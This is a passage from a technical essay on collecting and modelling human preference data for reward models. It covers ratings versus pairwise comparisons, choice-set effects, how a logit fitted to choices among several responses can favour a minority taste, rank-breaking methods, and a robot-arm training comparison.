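This stopped related pairs from counting as independent evidence, but the loss still didn't account for the other responses shown. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) quotes OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers as saying that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each "for cost reasons". Repeated labels could have shown where contractors disagreed.

Annotators for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, saw two responses and said which was better. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, do the same. For Nectar, a 2023 dataset, GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt once.

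### When the format changes the answer

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses. They used Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to generate five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. Human annotators and GPT-3.5 scored responses from 1 to 7, one at a time, and separately judged pairs, with "equal" as a possible answer. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences, so that a response scored 5 was preferred to one scored 4, and checked these against the direct comparisons.

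The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of 500 human comparisons and 58% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5. (The paper's text swaps these two percentages, but its results tables show the correct order.) Most of the mismatches involve ties. In about 45% of the human comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while in only 14% the formats produced opposite winners.

Ordinary disagreement between annotators could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format, giving half credit when only one of two labels was a tie. Agreement between a fourth annotator and the majority of three others was 62.7%. Scored the same way, agreement between the human ratings and comparisons is about 63%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first compares an individual with a majority, but they suggest that switching formats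 adds little to the disagreement already found within a single format.

The format had a clearer effect on which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses, then had people judge the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people made direct comparisons, Alpaca without a reward model won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-based model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-based model's picks won 45.1%. When people gave ratings instead, the ratings-based model improved on Alpaca alone by 5 points and the comparison-based model by 4.3. A developer who evaluates in only one format could therefore mistake a model trained in that format for a better one.

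Comparisons also cost more. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each of which the model judged in both orders. About 47% of the comparisons were ties, which the researchers discarded because the usual pairwise loss can't use them.

AI judges also seem more easily swayed by an answer's style when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which answer each of four open-weight models preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. They then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judges scored the answers separately from 1 to 7.

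In another test, Tripathi and colleagues paired a response with a rewritten version that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. They told the judges to consider only those instructions, so the right answer was a tie. When the judges scored each response separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, but direct comparisons produced ties in only 2% to 7%.

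These figures support scoring responses separately, with two reservations. First, the MT-Bench test measured changes in judgement rather than accuracy, and a low flip rate can reflect insensitivity as well as robustness. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip. Second, the researchers changed one of the two responses being compared, whereas choice-set dependence concerns changes in the other alternatives. Even if each response's score doesn't depend on the alternatives, a response that becomes slightly more appealing can overtake a close rival.

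Human experts agreed with one another more when they compared paintings than when they rated them, according to *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three genres, with five experts for each genre. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on each quality. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores, and this difference could by itself have made the comparisons steadier. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

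The two results are compatible because annotators can agree with one another and still be distracted. If they share a weakness for confident prose, they will agree about the wrong thing. Putting two items side by side makes small differences easier to see, which helps when the question is about those differences, as with brushwork in paintings. It does harm when the responses are equally correct and differ only in tone. The designs also differ. Each painting was compared with about 24 others, so the quirks of any one opponent could average out, while each rewritten answer in the MT-Bench test was compared with only one. Bansal and colleagues' mismatches fit either account, since a mismatch between two formats doesn't show which format is right.

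A developer can also combine scores with comparisons, because comparisons alone give an order but no fixed scale. Zhao and colleagues used as anchors the paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on, and used comparisons to order the other paintings around them. With the anchors, the scores from two statistical methods differed by an average of 0.157 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them.

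### What pairs can't reveal

Showing annotators fewer responses reduces the risk of context effects, but pairs hide differences in taste that larger sets can reveal. Suppose half of all annotators like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Annotators will then split evenly on every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, turn this into a proof. They describe each response by a list of features, such as relevance and style, and each annotator by a list of weights $\beta$ on those features. The annotator's score for a response is the weighted sum, and choices follow a logit. If half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$, then for any pair whose scores differ by $z$ for the first group, the overall probability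 of choosing the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-z) = \tfrac12$$

The answer is the same for every $\beta$, so asking infinitely many annotators about one pair each can't show whether the population is divided or indifferent.

Showing a third response helps distinguish annotators with opposing preferences from indifferent ones. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer score −2, 0 and 2 for people who like length, and the reverse for people who don't. Each group usually picks the short or long answer it prefers, so the medium answer gets about 12% of choices, whereas indifferent annotators would pick it a third of the time.

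The general theorem comes from economics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choice data can determine the whole distribution of weights in a population, without assuming that it has a particular shape. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for preference data, one choice per person is enough if the number of people is unlimited and four conditions hold:

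- Each choice set contains at least three alternatives.
- The features of every alternative vary in all directions around zero, though the range can be small.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the alternatives they see.
- The distribution of weights doesn't have very heavy tails. Formally, if $m_l$ is the average of $\|\beta\|^l$, every $m_l$ is finite and $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

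A short expansion explains the first condition. Let $z$ be one person's score for a response, and let the other responses score zero. The probability of choosing that response, from two and from three alternatives respectively, is

$$\frac{e^z}{e^z+1} = \frac12 + \frac{z}{4} - \frac{z^3}{48} + \dots \qquad\qquad \frac{e^z}{e^z+2} = \frac13 + \frac{2z}{9} + \frac{z^2}{27} - \dots$$

Pooling many people's choices averages each term. The average of $z$, which is the average taste, affects both formulas. The average of $z^2$ depends on how widely tastes vary, and it appears only with three alternatives because the two-way formula has no even powers. The proof by Fox and colleagues recovers the averages of successive powers this way until they determine the distribution.

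The remaining conditions depend on how the data is collected. A developer who sends medical prompts to doctors and coding prompts to programmers violates the independence condition, because people with different tastes then see different material. The variation condition fails if, for example, every detailed response in the dataset is also polite.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without a list of known features. In their model, people's scores for the responses follow a joint normal distribution, so that someone who likes "cat" will tend to like "feline" too. If all the average scores are equal, every pair splits evenly however strongly the scores are correlated. Choices from three alternatives fill the gap when combined with choices from pairs:

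$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is the best of the three})$$

This gives the probability of each full ranking of three alternatives. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine the averages and the correlations, once the arbitrary zero point and scale are fixed. A developer could collect rankings of three directly.

In practice, the gain from three-way choices may be modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each user. Their method sorts users into types and trains a model for each type. With three-way choices, its accuracy was 58.4% for each of the two opposed personalities, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65.1% against 63.4%. Models trained using the users' true types reached 71% to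 77%.

The simulated users also had fixed tastes, as both theorems require. Real annotators might change their preference between two responses when a third is shown. Under a model that assumes fixed tastes, some of that change would look like variety among annotators. Choices from a single set can't reveal this error, because some mixture of fixed tastes will fit any split of those choices. Larger sets therefore reveal more about who likes what only if the extra responses don't change what people like.

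### Where the responses come from

The easiest way to get candidates is to sample repeatedly from the model being trained, as Bansal and colleagues did with Alpaca. Many of the candidates will be close paraphrases, which lead to ties when annotators compare pairs and split votes when they choose from larger sets.

Sampling responses from several models gives annotators clearer contrasts, but it also makes quality correlate with which model wrote the response. Devine generated responses to 2,714 prompts with seven models and had GPT-4 rank them. GPT-4's own responses were the most common source of top-ranked examples, and two weaker models supplied the vast majority of bottom-ranked ones. A system trained on these extremes could learn GPT-4's style along with whatever made its answers better. Responses from weaker models can also act as decoys, shifting how annotators choose among the other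 responses.

Developers also choose which candidates to compare. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that learning efficiency depends on how decisive the comparisons are and how well they connect the responses. If some responses are compared only with one another, they can't be ranked against the rest. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each genre, and any two paintings were either compared directly or both compared with a third. In their test with a substitute for the expert labels, these pairs gave almost the same ranking as the full set (rank correlation 0.986).

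For unlabelled paintings, their 2026 pipeline replaces the experts with a vision-language model. The model first compares every pair in a reference pool of 50 images, then compares each new image with ten random members of the pool. This takes about 31,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of images would take 4.5 million. The ten pool members differ from image to image, but the method accounts for their ratings, so being preferred to a low-rated image counts for less. The scores still depend on the choice of pool.

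### What to store with each label

A published preference pair often consists of just a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, although storing more data would cost almost nothing compared with paying annotators. Checking whether the other responses affected the choice requires the whole set and the order in which the annotator saw it. If the dataset also records which model wrote each response, researchers can check whether the labels merely track the model. The time of each label, or its position in the session, lets them check whether contrast with earlier items affected it.

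Knowing which annotator gave each answer offers another way to find differences in taste. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that pairs are enough if each person judges many varied ones. Using pairs also avoids the extra context of larger sets. However, the number of varied pairs per person has to grow with the number of features in the reward. Estimating a person's weights on five features might take a few dozen pairs, but a reward model with thousands of features would need far more than anyone will label.

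*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without any information about annotators, no method that trains a model by minimising an average loss, as standard preference training does, can reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people. More data doesn't help. The paper also reports that with even minimal information about annotators, training can come closer to the average reward across different types of user.

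An even split can also mean that annotators had no preference and the form forced them to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proposes repeating questions and letting annotators abstain to help distinguish this from lasting differences between people. When a question is repeated, people in two firm camps should give the same answer both times, while about half of those who are guessing will change theirs. Repeated questions and abstentions only help if the dataset records who gave each answer and the training code keeps the abstentions.

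### Training annotators and stating the criterion

A developer can try to get people to answer the way the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), using a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid and collects points. Participants compared two partial routes. A person might prefer the route that earned more points so far, or the one that involved fewer bad decisions given what was possible. Training algorithms assume one rule or the other, and the two can favour different routes.

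The researchers taught ten people to apply the points rule and ten others to apply the decisions rule, and left a control group of ten untrained. Each person then judged 50 pairs. Both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than the control group did. Rewards learned from the group trained on decisions led to good play more often than rewards learned from the control group, but training on points led to comparatively poor play even though it also improved conformity to the rule.

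When people learned a rule in one game and then judged routes in another, the points rule carried over but the decisions rule didn't. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason, since the decisions rule takes more effort to calculate. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some rules and settings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend their training to change how people express a preference without changing what they want. They could check this in the game because they had taught everyone the scoring system, but there is no such system for a letter of condolence. Annotators who learned to ignore the other responses might produce data that fit a logit model well but misrepresent which letter people would want to receive. The experiments always showed two routes, so they don't show whether training can stop a third option from shifting a choice.

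A lighter intervention is to state the criterion before asking. An essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza might need nutritional facts for one assignment and an economic argument for another, and the better of two drafts depends on which. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide a reward model's error accordingly. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two responses and $\hat\Delta$ the model's estimate, with a subscript for the context each assumes. If the real context is $c$ and the model guesses $\hat c$, then

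$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the model is given the context. The second is the error from inferring the context incorrectly, which stating the context removes.

To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better response changes with the criterion. A reward model that didn't see the criterion was right 51% of the time, as expected from the design. With the criterion, it was right 86.7% of the time, and 98.5% after training on similar examples. These results show that reward models can use a stated criterion, but not that human labels become more consistent when annotators have one.

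Stating a criterion should help somewhat, because otherwise the alternatives shown can influence which quality comes to mind first. But it won't remove every effect. The students who compared rectangles knew they should pick the largest, yet decoys still shifted their choices. Tripathi and colleagues' judges had explicit instructions to consider only formatting, but still favoured assertive responses in direct comparisons.

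### Asking again

Repeated labels show which judgements are stable. Devine had GPT-4 rank each set of seven responses five times, shuffling their order each time. Only 8.4% of top-ranked responses came top in all five rankings, and 20.2% of bottom-ranked ones came bottom in all five. In five of six languages, a language model he trained on only the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings matched or beat one trained on all of them.

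The method requires five times as much labelling, and its filter tends to keep easy cases. It removes sets of close paraphrases because their order is arbitrary, and with human annotators it could also remove prompts on which people have real and opposite preferences. A consistent ranking can still depend on the choice set. Devine shuffled the order but kept the same seven responses, so a decoy that reliably raises the rank of a similar response would do so in all five rankings, and the set would pass the filter. To detect this effect, the developer has to change the other responses between repeats.

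The experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* suggests that asking people to defend their choices would catch few mistakes. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, four per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants detected 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many justified the response they had rejected. One person had chosen an answer connecting Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

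The swaps were hard to detect because the explanation page showed only one response and didn't identify it, so some people may have forgotten which text was which. Some explanations fitted the original choice even though the participant reported nothing wrong, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence of a firm preference. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because participants chose the original labels before any swap.

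*Aligning to Illusions* also measures the damage from unreliable labels by flipping random labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on pairs, the usual measure of quality, barely reflected the early damage, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs that were closest in score nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% that were furthest apart left it largely intact. Close pairs are also where a third response is most likely to change a judgement.

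The paper recommends asking annotators for their criteria before they choose, but doesn't test whether this helps. Developers could also show people the same pair again later, without reminding them of their first answer. This would be practical for a small sample of close pairs, and showing some of those pairs beside a different third response would help separate random inconsistency from the effect of the alternatives shown.

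## Fitting the standard model to choices among several responses

Some systems record only which of several responses a person picked. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest replies to a human agent helping a customer. The agent sends one of the replies, and that choice becomes training data. Fitting a multinomial logit, the obvious model for such data, can give the less popular kind of response the higher score, even if everyone has fixed tastes and nobody makes a mistake.

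### How a majority loses

Suppose 60% of people like casual answers and 40% like formal ones, and everyone is indifferent between two answers in the style they like. Each person sees two casual answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one formal answer, $b$. The people who like casual answers divide evenly between the two, so 30% of people choose $a_1$, 30% choose $a_2$ and 40% choose $b$. The numbers come from an example by Xu and colleagues, which doesn't specify the styles.

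A logit can reproduce this split exactly:

$$\frac{e^{r(b)}}{e^{r(a_1)}} = \frac{0.4}{0.3} \quad\text{so}\quad r(b) - r(a_1) = \ln\tfrac43 \approx 0.29$$

The formal answer gets the highest score. These scores imply that a casual answer would beat the formal one 43% of the time (3/7) if people saw only those two. In fact, without $a_1$ in the set, the same people would choose the casual answer 60% of the time, and its score would be higher by $\ln(3/2)$. As with "cat" and "feline", the second casual answer takes choices only from the first, yet in the logit it lowers the scores of both. More data doesn't help, because 30%, 30% and 40% are the true choice probabilities for this set.

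### How large the majority must be

In practice the mix of styles varies from set to set, because developers usually sample the responses from a model. Let $z$ be the share of the model's responses that are in the majority's preferred style, and $K$ the number of responses in each set. Only sets containing both styles show which one people prefer. In those mixed sets, the average share of responses in the majority's style is

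$$F(z) = \frac{z - z^K}{1 - z^K - (1-z)^K}$$

The denominator is the probability that a set is mixed. The numerator is the expected share of majority-style responses, leaving out sets that contain only those responses.

If both styles had equal scores, the logit would give every response in a set the same chance of being chosen. It would then predict that people choose the majority's style in a fraction $F(z)$ of mixed sets. The actual fraction is the majority's share of the population, $p$. If $p$ is below $F(z)$, the logit can fit the data only by scoring the majority's style lower than the minority's.

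With $z = 0.8$, the threshold for different set sizes is:

| Responses per set | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 / 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.288 / 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.3904 / 0.5888 | 0.66 |

With nine responses, the threshold is 0.77. For pairs it is one half, because every mixed pair has one response of each style. It is also one half for sets of any size if the model produces the two styles equally often. As $z$ approaches 1, the threshold approaches $(K-1)/K$, which is 75% for sets of four. So the more often a model writes in the style most people like, the larger the majority has to be for the reward model to rank that style first.

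Xu and colleagues prove that if $p$ is below the threshold, the RLHF policy's probability of writing in the majority's style tends to zero as the dataset grows. The same holds for DPO, which has the same optimal policy when it uses the same choice model. They also simulated a population with a 60% majority and a starting model that wrote in the majority's style 80% of the time. When people chose from pairs and the dataset was large enough, both methods produced policies that consistently wrote in the majority's style. When people chose from larger sets of responses, the policies consistently wrote in the minority's style. The proof doesn't cover sets of three in this simulation, because the threshold for them is exactly 60%. With unlimited data the two styles would have equal scores, and in any finite sample the style with the higher score depends on chance.

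The complete collapse also depends on how Xu and colleagues weight the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. They multiply the reward by the number of training examples, so the penalty matters less as data accumulates. With a fixed penalty, the error still shifts the policy but doesn't necessarily cause complete collapse. Suppose the reference policy writes casual answers two-thirds of the time and the reward model has the gap of $\ln(4/3)$ from the first example. Training then multiplies the odds of a casual answer by $(3/4)^{1/\beta}$, so the trained policy writes casually 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 10% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

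### Four ways to use the same judgements

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices, which might be more robust. Whether this helps depends on what the annotators reported. The table compares four treatments of the same population, with two casual answers and one formal answer in every set. The last column gives the share of people who would have to like casual answers for the fitted model to rank them first, which should be half.

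| What annotators report | How the developer fits it | Predicted wins for casual over formal | Support needed to rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | Multinomial logit | 43% | 67% |
| Best answer | Bradley-Terry, winner paired with each loser | 43% | 67% |
| Full ranking | Bradley-Terry, all pairs | 60% | 50% |
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | 67% | 44% |

Pairing the winner with each loser gives the same wrong answer as the logit. Out of 100 people, 60 choose a casual answer, and each of them contributes one pair in which casual beats formal, since their other pair is between the two casual answers. The 40 who choose the formal answer each contribute two pairs in which formal beats casual. The casual style therefore wins 60 of the 140 pairs between styles, or 43%. The threshold for random sets is also the same $F(z)$, so this conversion doesn't protect against the problem.

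Full rankings contain the missing information. Each of the 60 people who like casual answers ranks both of them above the formal one, which gives 120 pairs. The other 40 people rank the formal answer above both casual ones, which gives 80 pairs. The casual style therefore wins 60% of the pairs between styles, which matches the share of people who prefer it.

Splitting a ranking into pairs works for any population with fixed tastes. Whether a person ranks one response above another depends only on that person's scores for those two, so they order the two the same way in a long ranking as they would if shown only that pair. InstructGPT's developers converted their rankings this way, and so avoided this particular error. But if a third response changes someone's preference between the other two, as a decoy can, the pairs will still reflect that change.

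Plackett-Luce overstates the majority's lead. Write $w$ for the exponentiated score of a casual answer, with the formal answer's set to 1. The 60% who rank the casual answers first do so with probability $\frac{w}{2w+1} \cdot \frac{w}{w+1}$ under the model, and the 40% who rank the formal answer first with probability $\frac{1}{2w+1} \cdot \frac12$. The average log-likelihood is therefore

$$0.6 \ln \frac{w^2}{(2w+1)(w+1)} + 0.4 \ln \frac{1}{2(2w+1)}$$

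Setting its derivative to zero gives $0.8w^2 - w - 1.2 = 0$, so $w = 2$. The model therefore predicts that a casual answer beats the formal one two-thirds of the time.

The distortion comes from the second round of the ranking. In the first round, people split 30%, 30% and 40%, as before. Only those who put a casual answer first then choose between a casual and a formal answer, and they all choose the casual one. Plackett-Luce treats these choices as if they came from the whole population. Here the two distortions partly cancel and the order comes out right, but in a closer contest it might not. If only 45% of people liked casual answers, Plackett-Luce would still rank those answers first. With three casual answers and one formal, 41% would be enough for casual answers to rank first.

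### Which pairs to take from a ranking

Statisticians call the conversion of rankings into pairs "rank-breaking". A conversion is consistent if the estimated scores converge to the true ones as more rankings are collected, provided the rankings follow the assumed model. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), proved that using all pairs is consistent under Plackett-Luce. Pairing the item in a given position with every item below it is also consistent, and this includes pairing the winner with each loser. Pairing only neighbouring items is inconsistent unless all the items are equally good.

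Whether a way of converting rankings into pairs is consistent also depends on the assumed model. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) studies random utility models in which each item's score varies independently around its own average. If that variation is symmetric, as with a normal distribution, taking all pairs is the only consistent conversion. Taking only the best and worst items from each ranking is inconsistent under both Plackett-Luce and the symmetric models.

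The table compares the conversions on the earlier example of responses A, B and C, with exponentiated scores of 3, 2 and 1. For each conversion, it shows the odds of A beating C in the resulting pairs, next to the result for the population with casual and formal tastes.

| Pairs taken from each ranking | A over C if Plackett-Luce holds (true odds 3 to 1) | Casual over formal in the mixed population (true share 60%) |
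|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3 to 1 | 60% |
| Winner with each loser | 3 to 1 | 43% |
| Best with worst | 5 to 1 | 60% |
| Neighbours only | 2.3 to 1 | 60% |

Pairing the best response with the worst exaggerates differences in quality. People rank A first and C last with probability 1/3, and C first and A last with probability 1/15, so these pairs favor A over C by 5 to 1. Using all pairs is the only method that gives the right answer in both columns.

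Rankings can also be incomplete, for example when annotators name their top three and leave the rest unordered. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) studies how to convert such partial rankings into pairwise comparisons. Suppose an annotator says which of six items is fourth, which three are better and which two are worse, without ordering either group. Splitting this into every pair it implies, with equal weights, causes an error that remains however much data is collected. A consistent method uses only the comparisons between the fourth item and the two below it. This could matter for annotation forms that let people sort responses into groups, though Khetan and Oh assume that the form fixes the size of each group in advance.

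They also derive a weight of $1/(\kappa - p)$ for each comparison between the item in position $p$ of a set of $\kappa$ items and an item below it. When someone ranks seven responses, the winner's six comparisons count for one-sixth each, the runner-up's five count for one-fifth each, and so on, so every round has the same total weight. In simulations where annotators ranked only their top few items, weighting the pairs this way was as accurate as fitting Plackett-Luce directly, and more accurate than weighting them equally.

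Those simulations drew their data from Plackett-Luce. In the population with casual and formal tastes, where the casual style should win 60% of pairs, the same weights make it win 69% of the weighted pairs, slightly worse than the 67% from Plackett-Luce itself. Equal weights give the correct figure.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that if Plackett-Luce holds and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, both InstructGPT's method of splitting full rankings into all pairs and a direct Plackett-Luce fit converge to the true reward, but the direct fit has a smaller error once the dataset is large. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives another argument for longer rankings. When some preferences are almost certain, a small change in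 one probability can greatly change others, and the paper proves that Plackett-Luce with three or more items is less prone to this than Bradley-Terry.

For developers who have full rankings from people with varied tastes, splitting each ranking into all its pairs still looks like the safer default, because a somewhat noisier estimate is a smaller problem than one that converges to the wrong value. If developers know only the winner, no choice of pairs recovers the missing information. They would have to remove near-copies from the set before showing it to annotators, or ask annotators to rank the remaining responses.

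### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also tested the problem on a trained reward model, using language models that are now several generations old. Every example used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, and GPT-4 a more informative one. The researchers sampled 200 responses from each model, 100 for training and validation and 100 for testing.

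The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, telling it to imagine wanting a concise answer in 30% of cases and wanting to learn more in the other 70%. As a result, the simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, regardless of how many responses they saw. The two training sets each had 800 queries. Every query had one GPT-3.5 response, along with one GPT-4 response in the first set and three in the second. The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on each set, three times with different random seeds, and tested it on 1,000 pairs.

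The model trained on pairs picked the annotator's choice in about 70% of test pairs, which is what it would get by always picking GPT-4's answer. The model trained on sets of four was right in under 50% of pairs, worse than guessing, and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The reversal follows from the logit formula. In sets of four, about 30% of choices went to the single GPT-3.5 response. If the other 70% divided evenly among the three GPT-4 responses, each got about 23%. The GPT-3.5 response was then chosen about 1.3 times as often as any one of them, so the best-fitting logit scores GPT-3.5 higher. GPT-4 would have needed more than 75% of the choices to score higher, because three of the four responses in each set were from GPT-4.

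Xu and colleagues make a slip in their explanation. They imagine an annotator who picks a concise response over an informative one with probability 2/5, and write that, under IIA, adding two more informative responses would raise this probability to 2/3. In fact, IIA keeps the odds against each informative response at 2 to 3, so the probability falls to 2/(2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 2/11, or 18%. The 2/3 figure comes from inferring in the other direction, from the larger set to the pair. If a concise response gets 2/5 of the choices against three informative ones, and each of those gets 1/5, a logit fitted to that set predicts that the concise response would win 2/3 of the time against one of them. The slip doesn't affect their results, since an annotator who is indifferent among the informative responses would still choose the concise one 2/5 of the time in both sets.

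The experiment shows that a neural reward model can make the error the algebra predicts, but not how often this happens in practice. Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, though they say that others gave similar results. They simulated the choosers and wrote two tastes into the instructions. Every set had the same three-to-one ratio, so none contained a near-copy of GPT-3.5's response. In ordinary data the ratio would vary, and people's tastes would rarely divide so neatly by which model wrote the response.

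### Methods that fail even on pairs

In the failures so far, the reward model was wrong about which style people prefer. Some other training methods get each pairwise preference right and still produce a policy that favours the minority's style. One is inclusive learning, which aims to make the policy reflect the range of tastes in the population. If 60% of people like casual answers, the policy should write casually 60% of the time. Inclusive learning has no separate reward model and uses the logarithm of each response's probability as its reward.

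Suppose people compare one casual and one formal answer at a time, and 60% choose the casual one. Fitting these choices makes each casual answer 1.5 times as probable as each formal one. If there are 10 equivalent casual answers and $M$ equivalent formal ones, the total odds are $10 \times 1.5$ to $M$, so

$$P(\text{casual}) = \frac{15}{15 + M}$$

The result is 60%, as intended, with 10 formal answers, but it falls to 13% with 100 and 1.5% with 1,000. It falls because the policy's probability for a style is the sum over all the rewordings, whereas the number of possible rewordings doesn't affect a person choosing between two answers.

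Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has the same flaw. In Xu and colleagues' version, the loss for a pair is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a margin $\delta$, and it rises steadily as the lead falls below $\delta$. If we ignore the added penalty for drifting from the reference policy, a 60% majority for casual answers raises each one's lead only until it reaches $\delta$, which makes each casual answer $e^\delta$ times as probable as each formal answer. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of formal answers, so if there are enough of them, their total probability will exceed that of the casual ones.

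Standard DPO avoids this problem because its loss measures each response's probability relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a formal answer half the time, the formal answers share a total probability of one half, however many there are. DPO then multiplies the probability of each formal answer by the same factor, so the number of rewordings cancels out.

Xu and colleagues suggest that inclusive learning and SLiC would favour long responses. An idea that takes a thousand words has far more equivalent wordings than one that takes ten, so the longer idea could dominate even if most people prefer the shorter one. They don't test this on a language model. Their argument also depends on all rewordings of an idea being equally probable, while a real model might put most of the probability on a few of them.

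*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-copies can also distort an ordinary reward model trained on pairs. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), an RLHF policy almost always gave one of two responses, but switched almost entirely to the other when the data included a third response.

### Rankings and pairs in robot training

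*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compares Plackett-Luce with all-pairs splitting on the same kind of ranking data. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each of 182 rounds of feedback, the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked four groups of three, four or five images by how close the arm was to finishing the task. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings with one of the two methods and trained the arm on it. They ran every combination five times and measured how often the trained arm succeeded.

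| Images per ranking | Method | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | All pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | All pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| 5 | All pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Splitting into pairs did better in six of the nine comparisons, and Plackett-Luce in three. The largest gap, 26% against 7% for the button with five images, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the other gaps was significant even without the correction. Success varied so much between runs that five runs per condition could easily have missed a real difference.

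The near-tie is expected because both methods should converge to the same scores when there is a single correct order and Plackett-Luce is roughly right. How far a drawer is open is a matter of fact, so there were no groups with opposite tastes to split their choices among similar images. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about data in which people disagree about style. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also cites 2025 work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that splitting rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better than Plackett-Luce on the same feedback.

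Longer rankings did not clearly outperform pairwise choices either. When the vision-language model made four pairwise choices per round instead of four rankings, the arm succeeded 89% of the time with the drawer, 39% with the door and 38% with the button.

The choice of images seemed to matter much more. In a separate test with the drawer, the vision-language model ranked just one group of three images per round, and the researchers fitted the rankings with Plackett-Luce. The arm succeeded 27% of the time when they picked the images at random and 93% when they picked them from different stages of the task. Each figure averages only three runs, but the arm did better with the varied images in all three.

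## How the mix of compared responses shifts the learned reward

When annotators see only two responses at a time, a third response can't influence their choice between those two. But it still appears in other pairs, and the reward model must fit all the pairs with one score per response. Two responses can therefore swap places in the learned ranking when the other responses in the pool change, even if annotators' choices between those two stay the same.

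### Why the scores follow the Borda count

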